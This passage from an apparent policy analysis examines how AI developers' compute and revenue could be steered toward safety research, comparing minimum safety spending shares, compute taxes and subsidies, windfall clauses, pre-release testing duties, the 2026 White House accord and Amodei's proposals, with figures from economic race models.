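| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Slowdown from halving research compute | 29% | Below 19% | Above 45% |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% | Above 30% | No tested value |
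| Productivity of safety research, relative to the baseline | 100% | No tested value | Below 14% |

The answer also depends on how much customers value extra compute. If each additional unit is worth much less to them than the last, taking a large amount from them would remove units they value highly, so more of the compute should come from research.

Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing capability research, because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. That reading is reasonable, but some of those uses aren't research, so capability research's true share could be below 64%.

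Gan's model has no prices, so it can't be used to estimate how much revenue developers would lose under a customer-funded rule. Gan cites evidence that a 1% rise in price reduces demand for AI models by slightly more than 1%. If every developer served fewer customers, prices would rise, so total revenue might hardly change. A developer acting alone, however, would lose customers to its rivals. In either case, developers would still gain by having the best model, so the rule would fund safety without weakening the race for contested revenue.

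### Minimum spending shares

A rule setting a minimum share for safety would make a voluntary investment mandatory. In 2024, Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety.

If a one-third rule applied to research compute and customers still used 45% of all compute, capability research would fall to about 37% of the total and safety research would rise to 18%. As a rough estimate from Gan's equations, the takeoff period would last nearly 20 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 47%. This assumes that the developer obeys the rule and doesn't try to make up for lost speed.

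The effect of a required safety share depends on what it is a share of. A share of the compute held on one date becomes a smaller part of the total as the developer grows, as happened with OpenAI's 20% pledge. A share of revenue would grow with sales but require nothing from a company that sells nothing. A share of total compute lets a developer move chips from serving customers to capability research without doing more safety research, and developers in Gan's racing model do move chips this way. A share of research compute makes that harder. If one-third must go to safety, every two additional units of capability research require one more unit of safety research.

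A developer could still meet any of these targets by relabelling its work, and some genuine safety research also makes models more capable. Gan tested rules that a regulator had to set before knowing how well safety research works. These rules came within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable rule when safety work did not advance capability, but the gap reached 5.9 points when it did and customers could use all the freed compute. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning how much each safety project advances capability than from measuring how productive safety research is.

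The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research. This would keep revenue coming in while limiting the compute available for capability research. It would help only if developers couldn't use the revenue to buy enough new chips to offset that limit.

### Compute prices and subsidies

Revenue lets a developer buy more compute, much as a lower price would. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe. A disaster deprives every developer of the prize and imposes a further loss.

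Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster doubles its spending on both. That chance rises to 83% if doubling performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, but falls to 74% if doubling performance lowers those odds by 75%.

When the competing developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if safety gets harder fast enough as performance improves. In this example, doubling performance would have to cut the odds of safety by more than half. Nobody knows whether advanced AI meets that condition, so a tax on compute could delay the eventual system but make it more dangerous.

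Subsidising a single developer can also help or harm safety. A very large subsidy puts the developer far enough ahead to concentrate on safety without losing the race, while a small one may mostly go toward performance. Jensen and colleagues found that supporting a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but supporting one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes a disaster more likely.

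Customers may not make AI safer by buying from the most careful company. Their money acts like a subsidy that the company can spend on anything, and a modest difference in caution may not be enough to make that spending improve safety. A subsidy for safety compute alone would be better targeted, but the government would have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

### Sharing the winnings

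A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits they make from advanced AI. It changes what a developer gains by winning the race, but not its current budget. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 race model.

In the two-team example with a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. Suppose both firms value profits given to good causes at 80% of profits they keep, whichever firm gives them. Bova and colleagues' equations then give:

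| Share of winnings pledged | Chance of disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Both firms benefit because the clause leaves the loser better off and makes a disaster less likely. When firms already know their capabilities, some clause can guarantee full safety and benefit the leader, as long as the leader values donated profits at least half as much as its own. A leader that is already safe doesn't have this reason to join. Bova and colleagues also found that firms usually gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

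The clause may be hard to enforce, since a company that wins the race could become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Each firm may also prefer to let others make the sacrifice. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs.

Unless the clause also covers interim revenue, firms would still have a reason to cut precautions to win current customers. If the winner in the example keeps an additional 0.5 in contested revenue, pledging the whole final prize still leaves a 22% chance of disaster.

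In Gan's racing model, if arriving early no longer improved a developer's chance of winning the contested prize, capability research would fall from 50% of compute to 0.33%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If every developer instead published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%. But publication would help foreign rivals, and even a short delay or some secret research would restore part of the race. Publication could also take away much of the income developers now earn from having better models.

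### Safety duties before release

Governments could require developers to begin specified safety work before they sell a model, just as the 2022 drug law lets the FDA require that confirmatory trials begin before it approves a drug. For example, independent evaluators might need access to the model, an agreed set of tests and a realistic completion date before sales could start. The prospect of revenue would then give developers a reason to start the work. For the most dangerous capabilities, the rule would have to require that the tests be finished before sale, because withdrawing a model may not undo the harm.

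The US government already has some influence over releases. Under a June 2026 executive order, it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Also in June, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A government can therefore cut off a developer's product revenue, but an emergency restriction gives developers less guidance than a rule they know about in advance.

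A rule that makes every developer wait before releasing a new model costs each one less than waiting alone would. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion in new sales, plus $500 million from customers who switch to a rival's newer model. If every developer waits, the $500 million loss largely disappears. The rule removes part of the reward for rushing and still leaves developers with a business to protect.

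A rule that restricts only sales would still let a developer use an unreleased model in its own research. Delaying the model's release might even free compute for that research, since the model would have no customers yet.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, designs chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check its internal controls, hire an independent auditor, and give a board committee responsibility for the results. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety,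 according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Audits could make it harder for a company to neglect safety unnoticed. But Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in the racing model each developer has as much to gain from speed as before. The companies also don't have to publish the audit results. Publication would let customers avoid a developer with poor controls, and in Han and colleagues' model the risk of losing customers made product income an incentive for safety.

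In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also proposed civil penalties that would be tied to a company's global annual revenue and increase with repeated violations.

Tying fines to revenue would stop them from becoming trivial as companies grow. A fixed fine of $100 million is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, while 5% of annual revenue would be about $3.4 billion. A fine for skipping a test also takes effect before any catastrophe, so it can influence a developer that could not pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause.

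In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. One proposal would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the developer could sell the stronger model during the wait, it would keep earning money while part of its research slowed. This addresses the gap in rules about sales, although the developer could still spend the income on other capability research.

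### Enforcement

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports on an accord that its supporters call "morally binding". The accord depends on companies keeping their word when a rival gets ahead. In Gan's racing model, if one of three developers nearly stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

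Regulators could verify some rules more easily than others. Gan cites research showing that chip monitoring can help enforce limits on large training runs and that cloud companies can distinguish training from serving customers. Neither method separates safety research from capability research. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its safety estimate relied on rough labels. A limit on large training runs or a waiting period for internal use would avoid some of this difficulty, though regulators would still need access to the company's records.

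These questions remain open after a law passes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the implementation of California's frontier AI law and argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Competition law is another obstacle to agreements between developers. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests that regulators should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A promise to fund safety by serving fewer customers would be especially hard to defend because it would reduce output and could raise prices. A government rule would therefore carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement.

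### Protection of incumbents

Large companies can afford auditors, lawyers and testing teams more easily than new competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

Amodei has repeatedly argued that rules should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. Such an exemption would help most start-ups but not a new company trying to build a frontier model, the competitor that incumbents have most reason to fear.

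In some race models, fewer competitors means less danger, so protecting companies from competition isn't necessarily bad for safety. But the evidence from banks is a reason not to rely on protected profits to make companies careful. Public funding for testing new developers' models would reduce incumbents' advantage without lowering the safety standard. It would also keep more companies in the race, which could offset part of the benefit.

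### Foreign rivals

A country that slows its developers may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states could build advanced AI first. He wants democratic governments to manage the pace of development, coordinate with China on safety and keep export controls on chips.

In Gan's models, a common limit on capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% if it can delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months. With no deadline, the chance falls to 6%. The 12 months come from a judgement that a rival would need about a year to catch up, so a smaller lead would leave less time for safety research.

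Customer-funded safety avoids this problem because it does not delay any level of capability. The early version of the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% without giving up any of the lead. It could still send customers to foreign developers and increase their interim revenue. Domestic developers would then face better-funded rivals later in the race, an effect that Gan's model does not include. Governments could limit the loss of customers by agreeing on similar safety shares across countries, but each would need a way to check how foreign developers use their compute.
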